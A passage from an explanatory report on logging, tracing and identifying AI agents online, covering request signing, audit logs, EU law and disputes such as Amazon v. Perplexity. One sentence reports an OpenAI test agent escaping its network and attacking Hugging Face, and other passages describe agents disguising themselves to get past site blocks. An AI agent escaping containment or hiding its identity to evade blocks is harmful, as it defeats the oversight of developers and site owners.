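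Chan and colleagues suggest separate log categories for an agent's internal reasoning, its criticism of its own work and its use of memory. Memory matters when an agent works for weeks. If an agent saves a false note on Monday and acts on it on Friday, Friday's record shows the note among the inputs, but only a log of memory changes shows where it came from. Chan and colleagues would also record changes to the agent itself, such as updated weights, and how long it has been running.

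A deployer could log less than this by storing only summaries, a sample of actions, or actions above some level of significance. Such logs are cheaper and more private, and they may be enough to study how people use agents. They work badly for tracing, which usually starts from one particular action. If a deployer keeps a random tenth of its records, there is a 90% chance that the one the airline asks about is missing. A daily summary might show that the assistant cancelled 212 bookings, but not which session cancelled booking K7Q2.

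### Deployer, service and cloud logs

Three companies may have logs of the cancellation: the travel company, the airline and the cloud provider whose computers the assistant runs on.

| Log | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's log | The instructions, the model's inputs and outputs, the session and the account | What happened inside the service after the request arrived |
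| Service's log | The request, its signature and its effects | The agent's instructions, and what the agent did elsewhere |
| Cloud provider's audit log | Which program used which cloud resource, and when | Why it did so, and what it did outside that cloud |

The airline knows that the reference K7Q2 belonged to somebody else, while the travel company knows that it came from a forwarded email. Chan and colleagues point out that services have their own reasons to keep logs, since a service can study its logs and change an interface that agents abuse. Its logs can also show a pattern across deployers. If assistants from five companies all cancel the wrong seats, the fault may be in the airline's booking page.

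AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records activity in a customer's AWS account. For example, it could show that the assistant read a file in the travel company's storage there. AWS is previewing workload identities that make these entries more specific. According to Biometric Update, the preview covers only two AWS services, one for running packaged programs and one, Bedrock AgentCore, for running agents. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes IAM for Agents, which AWS announced at its 2026 conference, as giving every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity.

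A workload identity may still cover many sessions. According to AWS documentation, AgentCore creates an identity when a customer deploys an agent, and all of that agent's users could then share it. The audit log would identify the travel assistant but not the session, so the travel company would need its own log to find session 9127. Passing on the user's identity also helps. Teleport, which sells access-control software, can be set to attach a signed token naming the logged-in user to each request an agent makes. Without that setting, the request still reaches the tool but carries no information about the user.

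A cloud provider's logs become less useful once an agent leaves that cloud. AWS (2026) lets workloads obtain short-lived signed tokens for other companies' services, and administrators can audit the use of those tokens in CloudTrail. The other company's log has to record what the agent does with that access. Madelein van der Hout of the research firm Forrester thinks AWS can record what an agent does on AWS, but that the industry hasn't fully solved how to govern agents spread across several clouds and applications (Observer, *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want*, 2026). She also advises customers to seek independent checks when one company supplies the computers, the agent software and the security controls.

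Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations log their agents' actions and make named people answerable for them, according to Observer. Many organisations would struggle to keep good logs. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't accurately tell an agent's activity from a person's. The survey also found that 43% used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents act under a human user's identity. Aembit, which commissioned the survey, sells identity software for agents and could benefit from results that show a problem. Still, the figures show why a log's account field needs care, since it may name a login that several programs share or an employee who didn't take the action.

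### Finding one request among a hundred

The airline and the travel company also have to agree on which request they are discussing. Suppose the travel company sends the airline 3,000 signed requests a minute, or 50 a second. Because of network delays and small differences between clocks, the companies can match their times only to within a two-second window. The number of possible matches is the rate multiplied by the length of the window:

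50 requests per second × 2 seconds = 100 requests

If the travel company logged the contents of its requests, it could search them for K7Q2. If it left the contents out to protect its customers, it has 100 records that look much alike and up to 100 customers who might be responsible. More accurate clocks would narrow the window, but it would have to shrink to a fiftieth of a second to contain only one request on average.

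An airline that saved the `created` field from the signature headers can limit the search to one second, or about 50 requests, because the field uses the travel company's own clock. The signature itself may not distinguish between those 50 requests. With the minimal Web Bot Auth signature, every request signed in the same second with the same key and expiry time has the same signed text. Ed25519 always produces the same signature from the same key and text, so all 50 signatures would be identical.

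A unique value in each signed request solves the problem. It could be the optional nonce in Web Bot Auth, or a request ID in an extra header that the signature covers. The travel company has to log the value when it sends the request, and the airline has to log it on arrival. The trace then takes four steps:

1. The airline reports request `r-58c2`. The travel company searches for that value and finds one record instead of 100.
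2. The record leads to session 9127 and its instruction to cancel K7Q2.
3. The parent field leads to session 9120, where the company finds the forwarded email.
4. The account field leads to customer 3316, whom the company can ask what he wanted.

The same value can help detect a replayed request. If `r-58c2` appears twice in the airline's log but only once in the travel company's, somebody may have copied the request and sent it again, although an automatic retry by a proxy could look the same.

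*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) requires the caller to create the ID, because a caller that gets its ID from the server can't prove that it issued the request before the server received it. If the travel company creates the ID, it can also log it before sending the request, so it has a record even if the airline never replies.

### OpenTelemetry and the AGTP draft

Companies can combine their logs more easily if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry is an open project that provides standard ways for software to record its activity. It calls the record of one operation a span. A span has a start time, an end time and named fields, and it can link to the operation that caused it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies the fields for spans that record creating or calling an agent.

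The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP), Hood's much more ambitious proposal, would have agents send a new set of identifiers with each request and return a signed record with each response. Hood submitted the draft as an individual, and the IETF hasn't endorsed it. The June 2026 version was due to expire on 3 December.

| What an investigator needs | OpenTelemetry | AGTP draft |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.agent.version` | `agent_id` |
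| Session | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `session_id` |
| Parent | A link to the parent span | `prior_actions`, a list of other agents' records |
| User | No required or recommended field | `owner_id` and `principal_id` |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.response.model` | No field |
| Inputs and outputs | Only if the deployer turns them on | A hash of the request |

Neither format would record everything needed to trace the cancelled seat. An OpenTelemetry span could give the session and the model, but the travel company would have to look up the customer in its own database. An AGTP record would identify the responsible people directly. Its `owner_id` names whoever is accountable for the agent, and its `principal_id` names the person or service that delegated this request, if the server has checked that person's login. But the record wouldn't show which model made the mistake or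 include the forwarded email that caused it.

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model named in the response, which is useful because of the resellers described earlier. A difference between the two is a reason to investigate, though both fields still depend on what the host reports. The required provider field is less reliable because many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, so software may record `openai` when a different company runs the model. OpenTelemetry warns that this field may differ from the actual provider and suggests checking the model names and the server's address.

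Developers use these spans mainly to find faults and measure performance, so message contents are not recorded by default. The conventions also allow for sampling, where software keeps only some of its spans. A deployer that wants to answer complaints from outside would have to record message contents and keep every span, at least for actions such as purchases and cancellations.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, the MCP conventions also cover context propagation, which means passing an identifier with each call so that both sides can file their spans under the same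 job. If an agent and a tool at different companies did this, both companies could search for the same value, much like `r-58c2`. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now points to a separate repository, whose contents TrueFoundry describes as still in development.

AGTP links records more strictly. Each record contains a hash of the agent's previous one, so anyone checking the sequence can detect later edits, which matters if the log is to serve as evidence. When an action depends on another agent's action, the record must list that agent and the hash of its record. An investigator could then trace the cancellation back through agents at several companies. However, Hood leaves the rules for exchanging these records between companies for later. Both the airline and the travel company would also have to adopt AGTP, which requires servers to refuse any request that names an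 agent without naming its owner.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor it in use. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use and the database searched. It doesn't require other systems to log a session number, an account or a request ID, so a company could comply and still be unable to find a particular request in its logs.

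Under the EU AI Act, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market (Article 19) and the organisation that uses it (Article 26(6)) must each keep the automatically generated logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. For example, if a recruitment agency uses another company's hiring agent and both hold logs, both must keep them.

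None of these duties applied in 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force that July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Even then, most of the agents in this story will fall outside these articles, because booking flights, shopping and writing software aren't listed uses. The duty in Article 26(6) doesn't apply to people who use an agent for purely personal purposes. The three articles also don't require the airline to log what agents do on its website, and they don't give it a right to see the travel company's records. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered, but six months may be too short a time to keep its logs. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that hires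 people over a long period, where bias may become visible only after many decisions.

Hood claims that a high-risk system with an AGTP chain "maintains the records the EU AI Act requires". That claim needs caution because Hood's draft cites Article 20 for record-keeping, but Article 20 covers correcting or withdrawing systems that break the rules.

### Privacy and contracts without retention

The log used to clear customer 3316 also contains his email search, his colleague's booking and his travel plans. If he uses the same assistant for his doctor, his bank and his family, its log may reveal more about him than the records of any one of those services. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to watch than people, because so much agent activity passes through a few deployers. A government or a deployer could exploit this for surveillance.

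Business customers also worry that logs may contain their trade secrets. By 2024, companies selling access to language models offered some of these customers contracts that promised not to store inputs or outputs. Others let customers delete stored logs after a certain time. These promises had technical limits. Google's no-logging terms at the time still allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours, after which they would no longer be available to an investigator.

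Investigators may still be able to trace an agent under a no-retention contract, in which the company hosting the model agrees not to keep the text of sessions. A travel company with such a contract, for example, can keep its own log. But if the customer is a scammer, the scammer has the only full record of what the agent did and can delete it. The host may have little more than account and billing details.

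A deployer could store identifiers longer than contents. It might delete inputs and outputs after a month but keep the time, request ID, session, parent, account and model version for a year. Eight months later, it could still trace the cancellation to customer 3316, but the forwarded email would be gone, so the customer would again look responsible. Even a log without contents can be sensitive, since the name of a clinic's website and the time of each visit may reveal an illness.

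Logs that nobody can alter conflict with the right to have personal data erased, which EU data protection law grants in many cases. As one solution, Hood suggests blanking the personal fields and leaving the rest of the record so that the chain survives, but the draft doesn't explain how this would work. An AGTP record's identifier is a hash of the entire signed record, so blanking even one field would make the hash and the signature fail. A safer design would put only a random code for the person in the record and store the name in a separate file, which the company could delete without touching the chain. The draft does allow pseudonyms for owners.

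Chan and colleagues suggest matching the amount of logging to the risk, so that an agent trading on financial markets would face requirements at least as strict as those for human traders. Users could also have a say through data trusts, in which representatives decide how others may use the records.

They would limit both how much detail someone can see and how many records they can access. A researcher studying how often agents cancel bookings might need only totals, while someone investigating a fault might need individual records without names. Access could cover all records, only those that match an approved search, or only specific records requested for a compelling reason. Regulators may sometimes need names in bulk. The US regulator for futures markets, for example, collects identifying details of traders above a certain volume so that it can add up their positions across brokers.

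The airline needs much less than that. It can use a request ID to ask about a single action, so the travel company doesn't have to look through the sessions of up to 99 other customers. The company may not need to give the airline a name, since it can explain the mistake and help restore the passenger's seat itself.

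## How many agents identify themselves today?

The travel assistant signed its requests, so the airline could ask about a single cancellation. Few agents were signing their requests by late 2026, though the exact number depends on what one counts.

Suppose ten agent products each send the airline 1,000 requests a day, and three of them can sign requests. The first signs everything. The second signs a tenth of its requests as a test. The third signs only for customers who turned the feature on, who account for a fifth of its requests. The airline receives 1,000 + 100 + 200 = 1,300 signed requests out of 10,000. So 30% of the products can sign, but only 13% of the requests are signed. If the airline doesn't check signatures, it can't use them to identify any agents.

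Researchers have counted the agent products that can sign their requests, but nobody appears to have published what share of agents' requests are signed or how many sites check the signatures.

### Products that can sign

The best count comes from Staufer and colleagues, who looked at 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025:

- 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.
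- 7 published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges, which a site can use to verify them.
- 6 openly used strings like Chrome's together with home or local connections, so that their traffic resembles a person's.
- 1, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

These figures describe defaults. Thirteen of the 30 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents, and such platforms generally leave disclosure to the business, so an agent built on one could identify itself even though the platform doesn't require it.

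DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, reports in *The Agentic Threats & Industry Trends Defining 2026 (So Far)* (2026) that 80% of AI agents don't properly identify themselves. It accepts published address ranges, lookups of the domain name registered for an address, and Web Bot Auth as proper identification. In the index, 23 of 30 agents (77%) did not publish stable strings and address ranges. The samples and criteria differ, so the close match may be partly luck.

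Both counts give a little-used product the same weight as ChatGPT. The index also leaves out companies' internal agents and tools that take programming skill to set up, so it misses many agents that people build for themselves.

OpenAI had the most complete request signing in 2026. Its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* states that each request from this browser includes the three signature headers. At launch the browser couldn't log in to websites or complete payments, so its signed traffic included no purchases. It could still have made forty unpaid reservations at an airline that didn't require a login.

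In August 2025, Willison captured the headers of an earlier ChatGPT agent request. The user-agent string contained Chrome's name, while the `Signature-Agent` header contained `https://chatgpt.com`. The signature covered the site's name, the request method and the path. It also included a nonce and expired after an hour. This protected the request better than the minimal signature described earlier would have, but it didn't cover the request body.

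Google added Google-Agent to its documentation on 20 March 2026 and instructions for checking its signatures on 4 May, according to Google's *Changelog*. In *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, Google explains that it still treats signing as an experiment because the draft may change and sites have spent decades building systems around user-agent strings and IP addresses.

Amazon offers signing to other companies' agents through AgentCore Browser, a browser that companies can rent in Amazon's cloud for their agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) announced that customers can turn on signing. If the travel company rented its browsers there, it could start signing by changing a setting. But AWS warns that signing doesn't work in new browser windows or contexts (separate sessions within the browser) that a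 customer's code opens, so a customer could turn signing on and still send unsigned requests.

| Agent | Does it sign? | Which requests | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Yes | Each one | OpenAI, 2026 |
| Google-Agent | As a test | A subset of unstated size | Google, 2026 |
| Agents on AgentCore Browser | If the customer enables it | Those from the default browser context | AWS, in preview since October 2025 |
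| Meta's Muse agent | Since about 12 October 2026 | Few, as of the end of that month | Rijo, 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude | No signing documented | None | Staufer and colleagues, end of 2025 |
| Perplexity's Comet | No signing documented | None | Staufer and colleagues, end of 2025 |

The rows for Anthropic and Perplexity are the oldest, and either company may have started signing since. Both name some of their traffic. When a Claude user asks about a web page, the software that fetches it uses the name Claude-User. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude-User obeys robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a site's owner wants bots to avoid. Perplexity publishes the names PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, but *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented Perplexity fetching pages under undeclared names and from changing networks.

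The same supplier may sell tools that help sites recognise agents and tools that disguise them. Browserbase's *Agent Auth & Identity* describes offering agents a browser that bot-protection companies recognise, as well as proxies that send traffic through home internet connections. A site that knows an agent runs on Browserbase can't tell from that alone which of these to expect.

### The share of requests that carry a signature

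Cloudflare checks signatures for a large part of the web, so it is in a good position to measure the share of agent traffic that is signed. Its 2026 report on agent traffic, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, doesn't give this figure. In it, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report that more than half of internet traffic is non-human, that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for AI training, and that over 36% of crawler activity came from bots that mix several purposes. The company's public statistics page, Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights*, has panels for traffic by bot, the transparency of AI bots and the adoption of agent standards, but none for the share of agent traffic that is signed.

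DataDome (2026) counted 17.7 billion AI agent requests on its network from April to June 2026, and two Meta crawlers sent most of them. Meta was not reported to sign requests until October. If those crawlers sent no signatures from April to June, as seems likely, fewer than half of the requests were signed. The true share was probably far lower, since most other agents didn't sign either.

That total is also hard to compare with other figures because DataDome counts Meta's crawlers as agents, although they collect pages in bulk and don't book or buy anything. HUMAN Security, another company that detects bots, counts agentic traffic separately from crawlers and scrapers. Fortune (2026) reports that, by HUMAN's measure, traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or almost eightyfold. But a HUMAN representative quoted in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows,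 Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) put agentic behaviour at only about 2% of the traffic the company observed.

Vendors also sometimes disagree on whether agent traffic is rising or falling. Akamai, which delivers and filters traffic for large websites, saw agentic traffic fall in nearly every industry after the shopping week of late November 2025, even as its count of AI bots rose. DataDome counted 45% more agent requests in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. The periods, customers and definitions all differ, so both could be right.

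Chowdhury makes the same point about totals for all automated traffic, which don't count AI agents separately. The security company Imperva counted every request to its customers, including API calls, and found that automated clients made just over 53% of those requests in 2025. Cloudflare counted only requests for web pages and got 57.5% for June 2026.

Nearly all these numbers come from companies that sell bot management, and each sees mainly its own customers' traffic. Their business benefits when agent traffic is large and poorly identified, so their definitions are worth checking. The figures still deserve consideration because few others can see traffic on this scale.

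A neutral party could count signed requests exactly, but even it could only estimate the total number of agent requests, because some agents don't declare themselves. Suppose a network receives 1,000 requests from declared agents, and 900 have valid signatures. The signed share is 90%. If undeclared agents sent another 4,000 requests, the signed share of all agent requests is 900 out of 5,000, or 18%. A published figure would need to specify whether it covers all agents or only declared ones.

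### Sites that check

OpenAI lists Cloudflare, Akamai, HUMAN and the web host Vercel as companies that check its signatures automatically for their customers. One such company can bring checking to many sites at once. Weiss and colleagues estimate that more than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare's network.

Cloudflare uses the term "signed agent" for an agent that generally takes its directions from an end user rather than a single company. The infrastructure it runs on signs its requests, and it follows Cloudflare's policy for such agents. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, for instance, labels that agent's access "intermediary", which means that end users can control it. Bots that work for a single company belong to a separate "verified bots" programme, but they may sign their requests too. Counting only signed agents would therefore miss some of the clients that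 sign.

An automatic check has little effect until the site's owner decides what to do with the result. Akamai validates the signature and classifies the request, then its customer chooses whether to allow, challenge, delay or block it. OpenAI tells owners who use Akamai or Cloudflare to set up a rule that lets its browser in, while sites on Vercel need no extra step. AWS warns its customers that not all websites will recognise or allow signed agents, and that owners may block them regardless of the signature.

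A site can also check signatures itself. SeatGeek, which sells event tickets, wrote its own software to do this and published an account of the mistakes it had to avoid. These included treating the search terms after a path as part of the path, putting a second pair of quotation marks around the `Signature-Agent` value, and assuming that every signature covers the same components in the same order. Any of these mistakes makes the site check a genuine signature against the wrong text and reject it. SeatGeek's engineers found such errors by running real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's reference software and comparing the results.

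Checking signatures takes little computing time. Chowdhury's test software, which checks signatures and access terms and issues receipts, added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds per request on one virtual processor. The effort of setting up a check correctly and the lack of signed traffic are probably bigger obstacles for a small site.

Several published figures do not measure how many sites check agents' signatures, although they appear to. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score*, by Jesus and Morrison, describes Cloudflare's scan of the 200,000 most visited domains. For Web Bot Auth, the scan looks for a key directory, which a site needs if it runs agents that sign their requests. A site can check other companies' signatures without publishing keys.

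DataDome visited about 700,000 sites with a user-agent string imitating ChatGPT's, and 79.7% allowed the visit. At most about a fifth of the sites blocked it, and some of those may block anything that claims to be ChatGPT, including the real one. Some sites that allowed the visit may have detected the missing signature but let the visitor in because their pages are open to all.

DataDome also reports that 54% of its customers have policies for agents. Such a policy could rely on user-agent strings or IP addresses alone. DataDome's customers pay for bot management, so they are more likely than most companies to have a policy for agents.

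### Agents in a user's own browser

Voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth help a site find the deployer of an agent that signs its requests. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, goes too far in calling these systems ineffective because not all agents identify themselves. But some kinds of agent would remain unidentified even if every company in the table above signed every request.

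When an agent books a flight through the browser on a traveller's laptop, it uses the traveller's home connection and often the traveller's login, so the airline sees the booking as coming from a returning customer.

Web Bot Auth's format allows for these agents. The browser's maker could sign whatever the agent does, provided its software can separate the agent's clicks from the traveller's. The difficulty is where to keep the private key. If every copy of the browser contained the same key, somebody would extract it and sign as the browser's maker. If every copy had its own, each signature would point to one household, which Meunier and Major advise against. The maker could instead keep the key on its own servers and sign there, but it would then learn which sites the agent visits. A later version of the standard could cover these agents if it settled on one of these compromises and browser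 makers cooperated.

### Agents that people host themselves

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, appeared in late January 2026 and collected 60,000 GitHub stars in three days, according to DataDome. Its users can already sign their agents' requests under the current draft if they have a domain and publish a key there. A later version of the draft couldn't enforce this, because anyone with the source code can delete the part that signs. Chowdhury writes that his own design cannot force a client to sign either. Some makers of open-source agents also have little interest in helping sites identify them. Staufer and colleagues found that Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

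Signatures would also sometimes point to the wrong person. DataDome reports that attackers hijacked exposed copies of OpenClaw within weeks and used them as a botnet (a network of machines under an attacker's control). About half of the botnet's traffic searched other systems for weaknesses. If those copies had signed with their owners' keys, the signatures would have identified the owners, who were victims themselves. Identifying them would still have been useful, because an owner can shut the agent down and may have its logs.

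### SSH, email, package registries and APIs

Under the IETF's draft, Web Bot Auth signs only web (HTTP) requests, but agents that write software also use other channels. SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer, has no web headers to sign. The computer can record which key or account was used to log in, but, as with an API key, that doesn't show whether an agent was using it. Email has its own signatures, which can link a message to the sender's domain but don't show whether an agent wrote it. No revision of Web Bot Auth can add an agent label to SSH or email, so each would need its own.

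Package registries, from which programmers download ready-made software, are a closer fit. Uploads commonly travel over HTTP, so the signature format would work, but the working group's charter excludes APIs. Even if the IETF widened the charter, the signature would stay with the upload request, so programmers who installed the package later wouldn't receive a signature unless the package itself was also signed.

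The exclusion of APIs may matter more in the future. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index can reach outside tools through MCP instead of web pages. In the second quarter of 2026, DataDome saw peaks of almost 500,000 MCP requests a day, equal to about 0.25% of the 195 million or so agent requests its network handled on an average day.

### Agents in training and test runs

Model developers also run agents internally, to train them and test what they can do. The index omits these agents because it covers only public products. They also don't fit Cloudflare's definition of a signed agent well, because no end user directs them. A developer that expects a test to stay inside an isolated network has little reason to give the agent a signing key. When one of OpenAI's agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, its traffic carried nothing that identified OpenAI.

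The draft needs no change to cover such runs. A developer could send all web traffic leaving its test systems through a proxy that signs it, regardless of which experiment produced it. This works only if the agent doesn't find another way out, and it covers only HTTP. The developer could also reserve a block of IP addresses for test systems and publish it. This is a cruder label, but it would also cover SSH, and anyone attacked from one of those addresses would know which developer to contact.

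## Who can make agents identify themselves?

Many of the agents that websites can't recognise could identify themselves with existing tools, but their deployers often have good reasons not to. A site can block, charge or slow down an agent that identifies itself, while an agent that looks like a person using Chrome often gets in.

A simple comparison shows when honesty pays. Let a be the share of visits on which a site admits an agent that identifies itself, and let d be the share on which it detects and turns away an agent in disguise. The honest agent completes more visits only if

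a > 1 − d

Suppose a site admits identified agents on 50% of visits and detects and blocks disguised ones on 30%. (These figures are invented.) An agent would complete 50 of 100 visits if it identified itself and 70 if it disguised itself. The site could make identification the better choice by admitting more identified agents or detecting more disguised ones. It could also punish the agents it catches, for instance by cancelling their orders. But if the site admits no identified agents, an agent gains nothing by identifying itself.

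### Amazon and Perplexity

In 2025, the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. The browser on the user's computer then requests the next page from Amazon.

Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that an agent was active. Amazon could have used that string to block the Assistant. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI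 shopping bot*, Amazon claims that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal judge banned the Assistant from Amazon's store while the case continued, but the appeals court suspended the ban until it could hear Perplexity's appeal.

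Perplexity argued that the Assistant is only software that carries out its user's wishes, much as the Safari browser can fill in a customer's address at checkout. On this view, a customer who is allowed to shop at Amazon may use an agent to do it. Perplexity's spokesperson defended "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

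Amazon replied that Safari displays pages, whereas the Assistant navigates the store by itself, directed by Perplexity's servers. Amazon relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 case. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the same appeals court held in that case that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords.

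On 4 August 2026 the appeals court lifted the ban. The CFAA punishes anyone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Smith noted that the court in Power Ventures had assumed that the company accessed Facebook's computers. The judges also found that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

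The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws, based on the facts known at an early stage of the case. The ruling doesn't give agents all the rights of their users. Amazon can still try to block agents by technical means or sue over its terms of service, but it can't currently use the CFAA to make Comet's desktop agent identify itself.

On 10 September the appeals court left its decision in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then amended its complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity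 Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December the judge narrowed the suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling relied on Comet running on the user's computer, so its reasoning may not protect a version of the agent that contacts Amazon from Perplexity's own servers.

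### Muse and the airlines

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent less than two weeks after its launch on 8 September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency, as Bishop (2026) first reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon had already asked Meta to keep Muse out of its store. Its spokesperson said that apps that buy things for customers "should operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, and that Muse did not include it.

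Meta says that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it and asks the user to confirm sensitive actions. This addresses Amazon's concern about customers' credentials, but not its complaint that Muse visits without identifying itself.

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and wants their makers to accept a refusal, but these demands work against each other. A maker who expects a refusal has little reason to provide the label that makes refusing easy. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without a label, since Muse's users began to see warnings in the store, but a label would make recognition more reliable. About three weeks after the block, Meta began signing some of Muse's requests, though the timing alone doesn't show that the block was the reason.

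Amazon also has its own shopping agents, so it is excluding a competitor when it blocks Meta's. However, Amazon says its feature for buying from other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. This is consistent with what Amazon asks of Meta.

United Airlines went further on 11 November 2026, when it banned outside agents from its website and app unless they have its written permission. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* reports that the ban covers agents that only search for flights as well as those that book them, even if the traveller supervises every step. Search engines, ordinary browsers and assistive technology are exempt. Under its updated contract with passengers, United will cancel reservations made by agents,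 without notice, but will honour earlier ones, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. United hasn't approved any outside agent, so for now the ban applies even to agents that identify themselves.

United says that agents with a customer's password may make unintended purchases or spend frequent flyer miles, and that some of their actions may break federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. For example, passengers have to acknowledge at check-in that their bags contain no explosives. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, also gave the commercial reason that he doesn't want "another middleman", as quoted in Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. The security risks are real, but they don't explain the whole ban, because an agent that only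 looks up public fares needs no password.

Delta is more open to agents than United, though still cautious. According to Shaikh's *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents*, Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told Bloomberg that the airline can recognise agents and will respond to those looking for fares. It will allow only actions that it knows the customer wants, and his example was check-in, which United considers a legal risk. Bastian said Delta knows who the customer is but not who her agent is, which it could learn from an agent identifier. Southwest offers a plugin that lets people search its flights in ChatGPT and then pay on Southwest's website.

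These companies risk little business by turning agents away. Bastian called the volume of agent visits "quite modest". According to Engadget, Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in one week around Halloween and attributed 500 food orders and four rides to agents, or about one in 635,000. That count omits any agents that Uber mistook for people, but even a much larger number would give most companies little reason to admit agents in exchange for identification.

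### What companies can require

A popular website has the most direct influence because it can offer agents access in exchange for identification. For example, it could admit signed agents at normal speed and give unsigned automated visitors a CAPTCHA. According to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*, Walmart has partnered with Meta on Muse, and Expedia and Booking work with OpenAI. A small shop has less bargaining power because few companies would change their agents to reach it.

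Terms of service are a weaker tool. Search Engine Journal notes that Amazon's conditions bind the shopper and not Meta. United's terms are meant to bind the user, the agent's operator and the person the agent acts for, but a company could dispute that it agreed to terms its software merely encountered. Even an honest agent may not find the rule, since United's robots.txt file named no AI crawlers or agents on 14 November.

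Payment companies can help identify agents at checkout. Muse can pay with a single-use card generated by Link, a service of the payment company Stripe. Whoever issues a card for an agent could label its payments as coming from an agent, and card networks could require these labels and make deployers who omit them bear the cost of disputes. The labels could reveal even an agent in the user's own browser. They wouldn't work if the agent typed in the user's ordinary card number, and they would miss agents that don't pay for anything, such as the assistant that reserved forty seats.

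A cloud company can set conditions for renting its machines. Amazon lets customers of its agent browser choose whether to sign requests, but it could make signing the default or require it. Neither change would affect people who run agents at home.

Network companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai have the broadest reach. If one of them challenged every unsigned agent by default, the change would apply at once to all customers who kept that setting. Agents that people run at home would be challenged too, if the company could recognise them as agents.

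### Laws, standards and plans

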